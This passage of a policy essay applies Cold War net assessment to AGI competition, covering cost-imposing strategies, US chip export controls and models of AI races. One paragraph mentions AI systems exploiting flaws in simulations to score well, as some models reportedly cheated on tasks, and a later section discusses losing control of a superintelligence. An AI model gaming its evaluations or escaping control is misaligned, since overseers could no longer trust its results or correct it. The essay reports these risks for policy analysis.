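Krepinevich partly anticipated this. He expected the military to need priority access to commercial satellites in a crisis, and worried that a foreign supplier might exercise a "technological veto" over American operations. He compared this to the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain found that an ally could stop its military operation. In 2026, however, it was an American company, Anthropic, that objected to some military uses of its technology.

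For AGI, then, the acquisition issue is largely about what contracts allow and how quickly the government can get a new version. The analysis of allies has to include companies, as well as the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines. Fostering innovation would fall partly to non-military ministries, because much of AGI's effect on national power would come through science and the economy.

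### There may not be decades to adapt

In 1992 Marshall told the secretary, "We have time therefore to think through how we want to proceed." He suggested waiting two or three years, until budgets had settled, before concentrating on innovation. That was reasonable when the only country eager to compete was Russia, which couldn't afford to. Forecasts of AGI range from the next few years to the middle of the century, so a government can't count on having that much time.

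Some of the 1992 advice depends on change being slow. Krepinevich found that peacetime innovations succeeded when senior officers attracted talented younger ones and protected their careers. A junior officer can take twenty years to reach a senior post. If AGI came in five years, the government would have to bring in experienced outsiders or give young officials unusual authority.

His advice on buying equipment applies fairly well to AI. Because technology was changing quickly, he warned against replacing the whole force with new systems that would soon be out of date. He preferred to buy enough for realistic experiments and keep the ability to produce more at short notice. An agency could likewise test several models on real work, avoid long commitments to any one model, and arrange in advance for extra computing power.

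### The technology may not stay a tool

Krepinevich came closest to the dangers of advanced AI when he described a future war between two equally modern forces. Each would depend on a fragile information network, so whichever attacked first could blind the other. Both sides might therefore keep their forces on a "hair-trigger", with automated systems ready to fire on little warning. His account does not cover misaligned AI, because the danger he describes comes from machines that do exactly what their owners want.

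In the 1992 assessment, people think of new ways of fighting and machines help to carry them out. An AGI could also propose the plans and test them in simulations far faster than a human staff could follow. Krepinevich warned that people had rigged simulations to get the answers they wanted. An AI system rewarded for good results might learn to exploit a simulation's flaws, much as some of OpenAI's models may have learned to cheat on their tasks. A separate team would have to check the results, preferably with a simulation the system had never seen.

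This raises the question of whether anyone would notice an AI system going wrong in time to stop it, which Marshall did not have to consider. It also changes how an assessor should judge slow adoption. Watts treats the Air Force's rejection of the robotic weapon as a failure to adapt, caused partly by a culture of tight control over attacks. He is probably right if the weapon could reliably tell a missile launcher from a lorry, but if it couldn't, the officers were being careful. If a ministry or an army holds back from using AGI, an assessor would likewise need evidence of how reliable the system is before counting the delay as a weakness.

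## Cost-imposing strategies and AI chip export controls

Net assessors leave the choice of strategy to policymakers, and some American policymakers based theirs on what Marshall had learned about Soviet habits. A competitive strategy sets one side's lasting strengths against the other's lasting weaknesses. A cost-imposing strategy is a competitive strategy meant to make a rival spend more than the strategy itself costs, or spend money on less useful things. American export controls on AI chips also raise a rival's costs, but the extra spending may help the rival build its own chip industry.

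### A habit worth exploiting

At RAND in the 1950s and 1960s, Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus noticed that the Soviet Union spent remarkable sums on air defence. They attributed this partly to the German invasion of 1941 and partly to bureaucracy, since the Soviet Union had a separate air defence service with a leading place in the armed forces. According to Balzer, the country spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces from 1945 until the early 1960s. In the 1960s, missiles that these defences couldn't stop were replacing bombers as the main threat, but air defence still took 15 percent of military spending, which McNamara called "the greatest single military error in the world".

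Schlesinger thought the United States could encourage the error. If American bombers kept the Soviet air defence service busy, it would go on claiming money that might otherwise be spent on missiles aimed at American cities. In December 1974, as defence secretary, he told President Ford that the low-flying B-1 bomber would "force large air defense expenditures" and so draw money from "more worrisome Soviet programs". He gave a similar reason for developing cruise missiles.

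The idea wasn't unique to Marshall's circle. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) points out that McNamara had used it in January 1966 as part of his case for buying bombers.

### What the bombers cost

The Soviet response was large. Ekman lists more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft. One appraisal, which Weinberger used as defence secretary, put the cost of the missile systems alone at $120 billion. A team led by Krepinevich at the think tank CSBA concludes that the B-1 made the Soviet military invest in air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities".

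Ekman, an Air Force colonel, calculated the American costs, which admirers of the strategy seldom mention. The United States spent about $128 billion in 1987 dollars buying the bombers, from the B-47 to the B-2, and their refuelling tankers. On these figures, it spent slightly more than the Soviet Union.

Neither figure is complete. The Soviet one leaves out radars, guns and interceptor aircraft, while the American one leaves out crews, bases, fuel and later upgrades. Even complete totals would not be enough, because a cost-imposing strategy should be judged by the extra spending it causes on each side. The United States would have bought many of the bombers anyway to be able to attack the Soviet Union in a war, which makes the strategy look cheaper than $128 billion.

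But the Soviet Union, too, would have bought much of its air defence anyway. Balzer reports that it kept investing heavily in air defence even when McNamara was holding back American strategic forces. A habit this strong makes a rival's spending easy to predict, but it also means that much of the spending would have happened without provocation.

The Soviet air defences also had some value. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and better defences pushed the United States towards low-flying and then stealthy bombers, which were expensive, so the Soviet Union imposed some costs of its own. Ekman calls the case a "qualified success", which seems fair, though nobody has done the detailed accounting with Russian records needed to judge the extent of that success.

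He has similar doubts about some historians' claim that Britain imposed heavy costs on Germany by launching HMS *Dreadnought*. A 1991 study he cites found that the two countries put about equal resources into modernising their navies.

### Missile defence and the 1986 initiative

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles. It cost about $13 billion in fiscal years 1984 to 1988, according to an administration summary at the Reagan Library (1988).

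Ekman counts missile defence among the successes of cost imposition because it seems to have prompted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to admit that his country could no longer afford to compete. But Ekman also suggests that the Soviet Union chose not to match the programme, in which case the programme can't have forced it to spend very much.

The programme may have had more effect through Soviet politics. *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken, 2017) describes an argument among Soviet leaders over whether to compete in space weapons. Those who wanted to compete won at first, then lost credibility when they couldn't produce the weapons. Mahnken classes this as an attack on a rival's political system, which he distinguishes from imposing costs.

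The Pentagon made competitive strategies a formal initiative in 1986, under Weinberger. The aim was to "force the Soviets to perform less efficiently or effectively", a phrase quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. For example, Weinberger told Congress that a new stealthy fighter would make much of the Warsaw Pact's air defences obsolete, and that replacing those defences would have a "considerable cost in rubles and time". A Competitive Strategies Office, reporting directly to the secretary, was to plan such moves 15 to 20 years ahead.

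The initiative had few demonstrable achievements. David Andre, who reviewed its history, found that its council's advice never led the secretary to make a decision directly related to the long-term competition. John Battilega, another analyst, thought the initiative was "probably effective" while the Soviet Union lasted. It ended after about four years, far too soon to test plans meant to run for fifteen or more. The usual examples, the bomber programmes and missile defence, both began before the initiative.

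### Did any of this strain the Soviet economy?

Military spending was very probably a heavy burden on the Soviet economy, but it is much harder to show that American strategy added a lot to that burden. Balzer reports that Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8 percent in the mid-1980s, as the B-1 and new American missiles entered service.

As a rough estimate, suppose the military took 25 percent of Soviet output, the middle of Marshall's 1987 range, and air defence still took 15 percent of military spending, as it had in the 1960s. Air defence would then have cost nearly 4 percent of output. An 8 percent rise in that budget would have cost about another 0.3 percent, a real burden but too small to bring down an economy.

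Total Soviet military spending doesn't seem to have surged either. In January 1987 The Christian Science Monitor, citing Weinberger's annual report, said that spending had levelled off over the previous decade. This counts against the popular story that the United States bankrupted the Soviet Union by making it spend ever more. It fits Schlesinger's narrower aim better, because if air defence grew while the total stayed flat, something else had to shrink. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, also said competitive strategies were not meant to bankrupt the Soviet Union. He wanted to influence how it divided its military budget.

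Ekman thinks the strategies probably contributed "in some way" to the Soviet collapse. The evidence doesn't support anything much stronger.

### Did it make war more likely?

Some of these strategies worked by frightening the Soviet leadership. Balzer writes approvingly that accurate missiles and limited attack plans would "exacerbate the Kremlin's fear for regime survival". But Soviet officials already expected an American first strike, and a government that expects an attack has a reason to attack first. ONA's interviews don't show how much of this fear came from cost-imposing strategies, since Soviet officers had other reasons for it.

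The risk probably depended on the weapon. Bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back, so they are a poorer way to start a surprise attack than accurate missiles, which arrive in minutes. If both made the Soviet Union spend the same amount on defence, bombers would have been the safer choice.

Ekman advises against cost imposition when relations are already precarious, no matter how good the financial return. He also notes a theory that arms races are most likely to lead to war early on, before the two sides understand each other's intentions.

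### When the strategy pays

A cost-imposing strategy works only if the rival has a habit that will outlast the years it takes to exploit it. The rival must also see itself as competing in the area concerned. Otherwise it may not respond, and the side that started the contest bears the whole cost.

The strategy must also cost the rival more than it costs the side using it. China now has this advantage over the United States in missiles. By December 2012 it had deployed more than 1,100 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan, according to Ekman, while a single American THAAD battery, which can shoot down such missiles over a small area, cost about $800 million. China can also rely on the United States to keep defending its allies and bases near China, because they can't move.

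Finally, the rival must get little of value for its money. The sum below uses made-up points to show how much this matters. The gain is the rival's extra cost, minus one's own cost, minus the value of what the rival builds. A point gained by the rival counts as a point lost by one's own side.

| | Rival builds useless air defence | Rival builds a chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's extra cost | 40 | 40 |
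| Own cost | 10 | 10 |
| Value of what the rival builds | 0 | 25 |
| Gain | 30 | 5 |

The rival pays four times as much as its opponent in both cases, so an assessor who looked only at the cost ratio would call the two cases equally successful. If the chip industry were worth more than 30, the strategy would do more harm than good.

The result also changes if the rival had planned some of the spending anyway. Suppose it would have done half the work on its chip industry without provocation. Only the other half counts, so the extra cost falls to 20 and the extra value to 12.5. The rival's net loss is then 7.5, which is less than one's own cost of 10, so the strategy loses 2.5 points.

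Ekman also discusses a problem raised by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict. A rival that has to spend more on air defence may take the money from consumers instead of from its missile forces, which would leave it poorer but no less dangerous. Ekman suggests that cost imposition would work better if both countries had agreed to limit their military budgets, since money for one weapon would then have to come from another.

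### Denying chips or making them expensive

Export controls can aim to deny a rival the chips it needs or to impose costs on it. Cost imposition succeeds even if the rival gets the chips, as long as it pays much more for them, whether to smugglers, foreign data centres or less efficient factories at home.

The difference between denial and cost imposition matters when officials decide what to do about a loophole. Suppose a Chinese company buys smuggled chips at twice the normal price. The controls have failed as denial but partly worked as cost imposition, and closing the loophole might even backfire if the company then put its money into a domestic chipmaker.

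Denial and cost imposition also need different evidence. To assess denial, an analyst needs to know how much computing power Chinese developers can use. Assessing cost imposition also requires knowing what they paid for it and what lasting benefit they got from the spending. If a government doesn't say which aim it is pursuing, it can usually find some figure that makes the policy look successful.

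Export controls are a more literal form of denial than the military kind. Mahnken describes a strategy of denial as one that convinces a rival's leaders that they can't get what they want by force. The controls are meant to keep AI chips from China, so they could work even if Chinese leaders remained convinced that China would win.

### The controls since 2022

The current controls began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, to China. A year later BIS widened the rules to close loopholes. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the changes were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make high-end chips. From November 2023 companies also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned firms outside China.

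In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement caused confusion about the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned firms. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, so some exporters may have thought that it no longer applied either.

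According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on May 31, 2026 that the licence requirement still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences for 18 months, although Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. Until further notice, BIS let data centres keep using chips they might have received without a valid licence.

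Meanwhile the government had made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default, as before. The exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. Total shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

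That cap is a fairly loose form of denial, since China could receive one H200 for every two that American customers get. But American customers can also buy newer chips, so the overall gap in computing power would be wider than two to one.

The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main change, which concerns Chinese companies renting computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units on the official scale of processing performance. Chips in the H200's class score below 21,000 each, so a Chinese customer could rent at least 570 of them before the rule applied.

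BIS also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that chips would be diverted from those countries, but it exempted many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

### What they have cost each side

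The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that would be about a million chips. This is one firm's estimate, but even half as many would be a serious failure for a policy meant to deny China these chips.

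Enforcement is also in dispute. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, to find out whether officials mishandled it.

On the American side, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. That overstates the loss to the United States, because delayed business may come back and some of the companies are probably foreign. For comparison, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ended October 25, twice as much as a year earlier.

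According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing chips in China. The company has therefore given up on a large market, at least for now, while growing very fast. If it can sell every chip it makes, losing a Chinese order costs it little, because another customer will buy the chips. The loss would be more serious if demand elsewhere fell, or if Chinese buyers got used to a competitor's chips and software and never came back.

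The costs to China are harder to estimate. They should include the premium that buyers pay for smuggled chips, the work lost because domestic chips are slower, and whatever Beijing pays its chipmakers beyond what it would have paid without the controls. The total subsidy is a poor measure of that extra spending because Beijing would have paid some of it anyway, and total Soviet spending on air defence was a poor measure for the same reason. Chinese chip output should be counted partly as a benefit to China, since it is what the spending buys.

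### The case that controls buy decisive time

Supporters of the controls can argue that AGI may come before China can build enough good chips of its own. New factories take years, and the American lead is so short that even a small delay could decide who gets AGI first.

Computing power also affects the speed of research. In Cotra's simple model of AI progress, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If China had a fifth as much computing power as the United States, roughly the ratio in identified AI clusters, and an equally good research workforce, its algorithms would improve at about 45 percent of the American pace. If AI did all the research, the same chips would have to supply the labour as well, and the pace would fall to 20 percent. On this reasoning, denying China chips would slow its progress more as AI takes over research.

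The calculation leaves out what China can learn from American work, including through distillation. It also attributes the whole gap to the controls, although American companies would probably have more chips than Chinese ones even under free trade. And since a modest number of chips can be enough to train a strong model, denying China chips is more likely to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve.

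Denial could also be more dangerous if AGI is near. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to fall permanently behind might take risks they would otherwise avoid. The controls also give them less reason to protect Taiwan's chip factories, because China can't buy the best chips made there and so would lose less if the factories were destroyed.

### The case that they speed Chinese self-sufficiency

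Critics can reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers captive customers, which subsidies can't easily provide. A Chinese AI company that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have little reason to use worse ones from a domestic supplier. Once it has to use them, its engineers find the faults and adapt their software, and its orders pay for the next generation of chips.

The November rule may add to this. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers could move training back to China and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. That would increase demand for chips inside China, where domestic suppliers are easiest to use.

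The comparison with Soviet air defence is weakest here because a chip industry can earn money, supply the army and sell abroad, while a missile battery on the Arctic coast had no civilian customers. Balzer also notes that the Soviet Union was cut off from the world economy and had a weak defence industry, neither of which is true of China. Ekman warns that a rival under pressure may make an unexpected technological breakthrough. Chinese AI companies, for example, could find a way to train good models with fewer chips, which would reduce the value of the American lead in computing power.

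But Beijing seems to want self-sufficiency whether or not American chips are for sale, since its own regulators have discouraged purchases from Nvidia. Ten months after Washington began considering H200 sales case by case, Nvidia still expects no data-centre chip revenue from China in the coming quarter. American officials may be refusing licences, Chinese buyers may be holding back, or Nvidia may be forecasting cautiously. If Chinese buyers are holding back, the controls contribute less to China's drive for self-sufficiency than critics suppose, and lifting them would do little to stop it.

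The sum shows why people who disagree about when AGI will arrive also disagree about the controls. If AGI arrives before China's chip industry matures, the industry is worth almost nothing, and the gain is close to 30. If AGI arrives much later, the industry might take foreign customers from American companies and be worth 45, which would turn the gain into a loss of 15. With these values, the controls would break even at a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives before the industry matures. Any benefit from denial itself would lower that threshold.

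Controls on chipmaking machines could improve the result at either date, because they reduce what China gets for its money. If they cut the value of the Chinese industry from 25 to 10 without changing anything else, the gain in the original example would rise from 5 to 20. The United States can't impose these controls alone, since the leading chip factories depend on Dutch machines. The Netherlands would lose some sales for as long as the policy lasted, so an assessor should count those losses too, and ask how long the Dutch government would accept them.

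## Whether competitive framing encourages racing

Strategies that impose costs on China assume that the United States should compete with it. Some critics think that even comparing the two countries makes a dangerous race more likely. They argue that an office assigned to determine who is ahead will keep finding gaps, which officials and companies will use to demand faster AI development. They expect AI developers to then take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

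In 2021, The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* predicted that the advice a commission had given Congress on AI would fuel a new arms race. The commission had warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, and it wanted the government to "organize to win". The article compared this to Cold War claims that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles.

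### The bomber and missile gaps

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same few bombers past Western visitors more than once. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress added roughly $900 million to the Air Force's budget. American spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that summer and found far fewer bombers than the analysts had feared.

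In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that the Soviet government wanted the United States to think itself too far behind to compete. Instead, fearing a "missile gap", the United States hurried to build its own. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 American officials learned that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

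Both scares came from bad estimates of Soviet forces, not from net assessments. People with a stake in the answer made some of these estimates. In June 1961 Air Force intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had at least 120 missile launchers. Army and Navy intelligence, whose services competed with the Air Force for money, thought it had only a few.

A correct comparison of American and Soviet missile forces would have ended the belief in a missile gap years earlier. But an assessment office would have worked from the same intelligence that led to that belief, and its approval might have made the mistake more convincing.

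Accurate figures can also suggest a gap if someone chooses the measure selectively. China leads on four of the nine rows in the skeleton balance, so an official who wants a bigger budget can easily find an alarming figure.

### Demands for speed without a gap

The missile gap clearly led to demands for speed, but most of the American build-up came after officials knew the gap did not exist. The United States went from 40 long-range missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of these were already on order, and officials expected Soviet production to grow, but they continued the build-up even after learning that they were ahead.

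Fear of being behind also helped to start work on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near success, but by then there were other reasons to continue the Manhattan Project, and it carried on.

Recent calls for an AGI race did not depend on a gap either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) puts first among its ten key recommendations that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to have broad power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the secretary of defence to put AI projects in the highest priority class for supplies. All 12 members voted to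 approve the report.

Yet the commission thought the United States led in AI models. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" across important technologies, with each leading in some. China had published more research articles, 575,258 to 359,415, but Marshall distrusted this kind of count.

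A few months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that grew out of the commission The Nation had criticised, published its AGI paper in *Memos to the President*. The memo compares American and Chinese technology, ambitions and infrastructure, as a net assessor might. It finds that American companies lead in frontier models, and that private AI investment in the United States in 2023 was almost nine times China's. China has more electricity and, in the think tank's view, is better organised to pursue AGI. The memo calls for several "moonshot" programmes at once, including an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI systems.

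The memo's subject line refers to ideas "to Ensure America Wins", so its writers had settled on the goal before they compared the two countries. If China had been ahead, they would presumably have asked for the same programmes to catch up. This counts against the idea that gaps cause the demand for speed, but it supports the broader charge that racing starts when people decide that the aim is to win.

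*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows how much that decision can matter. In its model of an arms race, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If the multiple is one and both countries gain 10 points of capability, neither is safer, but a country that pauses while the other gains 10 loses 10 points of security. Each country therefore keeps going. The formula contains no direct penalty for a disaster that ruins both countries. Similarly, a balance between two countries can stay at 1:1 while the risk they share grows.

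### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

If the assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but the amount of construction and electricity involved would make that hard. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety.

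An American victory would bring its own dangers. Losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic. A country could probably get that far ahead only if its AI improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overpower their own government and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

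Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

That low threshold depends on how little a lone racer gains. If racing alone were worth 9, a government would have to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival had stopped before it stopped too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped.

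They also give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Racing therefore halves the risk. An agreement would make holding back the better choice if inspections could bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

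Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that a superintelligence project could be detected, because they expect it to need enormous data centres that look different from ordinary commercial ones. They concede that better algorithms could make such projects harder to spot, and Anthropic's disclosures about training compute suggest that this is a real possibility. Frontier AI has also developed inside commercial companies, so inspectors might have no separate project to look for.

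Another response is to reject the argument's military assumption, as the political scientist James Fearon does in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He doubts that AGI could reliably destroy a nuclear power's weapons in a first strike or stop its missiles, partly because nobody could test such a plan. If he is right, the military case for racing is much weaker, and so is the trap. Countries could still race for economic gain, which Katzke and Futerman mostly leave aside. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a false belief in a decisive advantage could still start a war.

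### When knowing a rival's position is dangerous

An assessment office tells its government where the rival stands. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge could be harmful. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to go faster. The danger increases as the teams know more about one another's capabilities.

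Their model assumes that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their version, two states choose how much performance to give up for safety, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In one of their examples, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and the states are very hostile. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities makes disaster less likely when decisiveness is below 6 and more likely above it. At 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

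In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability cut fewer corners, because cutting them is unlikely to change the result, while states that learn they are close cut more to get ahead. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with hostility at 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, a front-runner with a capability lead of 0.45 chooses a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster. If the lead is 0.09, that chance falls to 10 percent.

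The commission's phrase "neck and neck" may be the worst message to give two hostile governments that think a small lead will decide everything. An assessor who had to report a close race could at least examine whether a small lead would be decisive.

Other models complicate this. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gap makes a race safer when the rivalry is mild but more dangerous when it is bitter. All these models assume that public knowledge is accurate, whereas the bomber and missile scares came from errors.

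Knowing whether a rival has stopped may be more useful than knowing how far it has got. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both. Stopping is permanent in the model. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, but if they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster comes.

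However, more transparency can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other. Faster news makes each firm more willing to wait for the other to stop first, so neither stops. Even faster news solves the problem, because a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately. By this reasoning, an assessor who could quickly confirm a real Chinese slowdown would do more for safety than one who measured the gap precisely.

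An assessor's publications can also affect the rival. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that warns the public about a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, and speed up in response. The competitor does so only if the danger is a strong enough sign of progress and it could still match that progress. In the model, adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to cause this response, which is a reason for assessors to share some findings privately.

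### What people do in race games

The best experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The company with the most progress at the end won a prize, but unsafe choices raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

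The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. A rival's behavior mattered more. When two players were level and one had just played safe, the odds that this player would play unsafe next were about 80 percent higher if the other had played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though this result was less robust.

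This fits the charge fairly well, since the people who took more risks were those who could see they were losing. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every player could see the rival's position, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made people more careful. And the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a loss of control over AI could harm everyone.

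*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game adopted more extreme policies than people did. An assessor who used AI players in a war game might therefore see more reckless racing, or more caution, than real officials would show.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes longer role-playing games. In most of them, states raced indirectly, by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. Katzke and Futerman also cite the finding that states in second place regularly turned to military force in these games.

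A game's design can encourage racing. Players who can see only their own progress have less reason to think about shared harm. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an earlier game that gave players roles such as the heads of Alphabet and Tencent, and also tracked harm to everyone with a score called "world chaos".

### In defence of asking who is ahead

A defender of net assessment can argue that the commission and the think tank went straight from making a comparison to proposing a programme, which Marshall had told his staff not to do. An assessor who stopped at diagnosis would have left leaders to decide whether the findings called for a race.

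The method can also show that a rival is weaker than people fear. An analyst who had known about the Soviet bombers' unreliable engines, or the four missiles of 1961, could have argued for less spending. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, thinks the greatest danger of the AGI race is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do. An office that reduced this uncertainty would make miscalculation less likely. (Kreps also thinks a faster and more open race might be safer, while Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners.)

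Finally, an assessor can ask whether a competition is worth having. In some rivalries, both sides lose more than either could gain. The official 1963 comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union, for example, found that nuclear war would ruin both countries. Studying a rival's fears and habits can also help negotiators reach an agreement, as well as help planners find a weakness.

This is a good defence of what the method can do, but ONA's record is less reassuring. Its best-known work on the nuclear balance mostly concerned relative advantage and encouraged new weapons. Evidence of a rival's weakness doesn't always calm people, either. Marshall's high estimates of the Soviet military burden could have been a reason to relax, but they also suggested that more pressure would work.

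### China's own reasons to compete

Another reply to the charge is that China will compete however Washington describes the competition. In July 2017, years before either American commission reported, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan came two months after AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Go. That success by an American company probably did more to spur Chinese ambition than anything American officials had said about a race.

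By January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project had identified two Beijing institutes that openly aimed to achieve AGI. China released its "AI Plus" plan that August, and in October the Communist Party called for using AI throughout industry in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. By 2026, Chinese developers were only months behind the leading American developers.

China plainly intends to compete in AI, but the evidence that its leaders are racing for AGI in particular is weaker, because its national plans mostly concern using AI in the economy. A Chinese company's wish to catch up is also weak evidence of what the government would accept in a negotiation.

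American talk of a race may not alarm Chinese readers. The state-owned China Daily (2024) reported that experts thought the Review Commission's report made Washington seem weak and on the defensive.

Even so, American choices may affect how China competes. A country that would compete anyway might compete faster, or with less care, if it thought its rival was cutting corners. So changing how Washington talks about the competition would not end it, but might affect how dangerous it becomes.

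### How much does the framing matter?

Companies have strong reasons to race even without encouragement from governments. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, without assuming any rivalry between countries. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

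Ding gives a real example of competition that did not depend on a government announcing a gap. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Company leaders also describe a problem of trust. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their remarks suggest that softer language alone would not make them stop.

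Framing alone can change behaviour. In a 2004 study, the psychologist Varda Liberman and colleagues had people play the same prisoner's dilemma under two names. About two-thirds cooperated when it was called the "Community Game", and about a third did when it was called the "Wall Street Game". Governments have more information and more at stake than the participants, so the effect on them could be much smaller.

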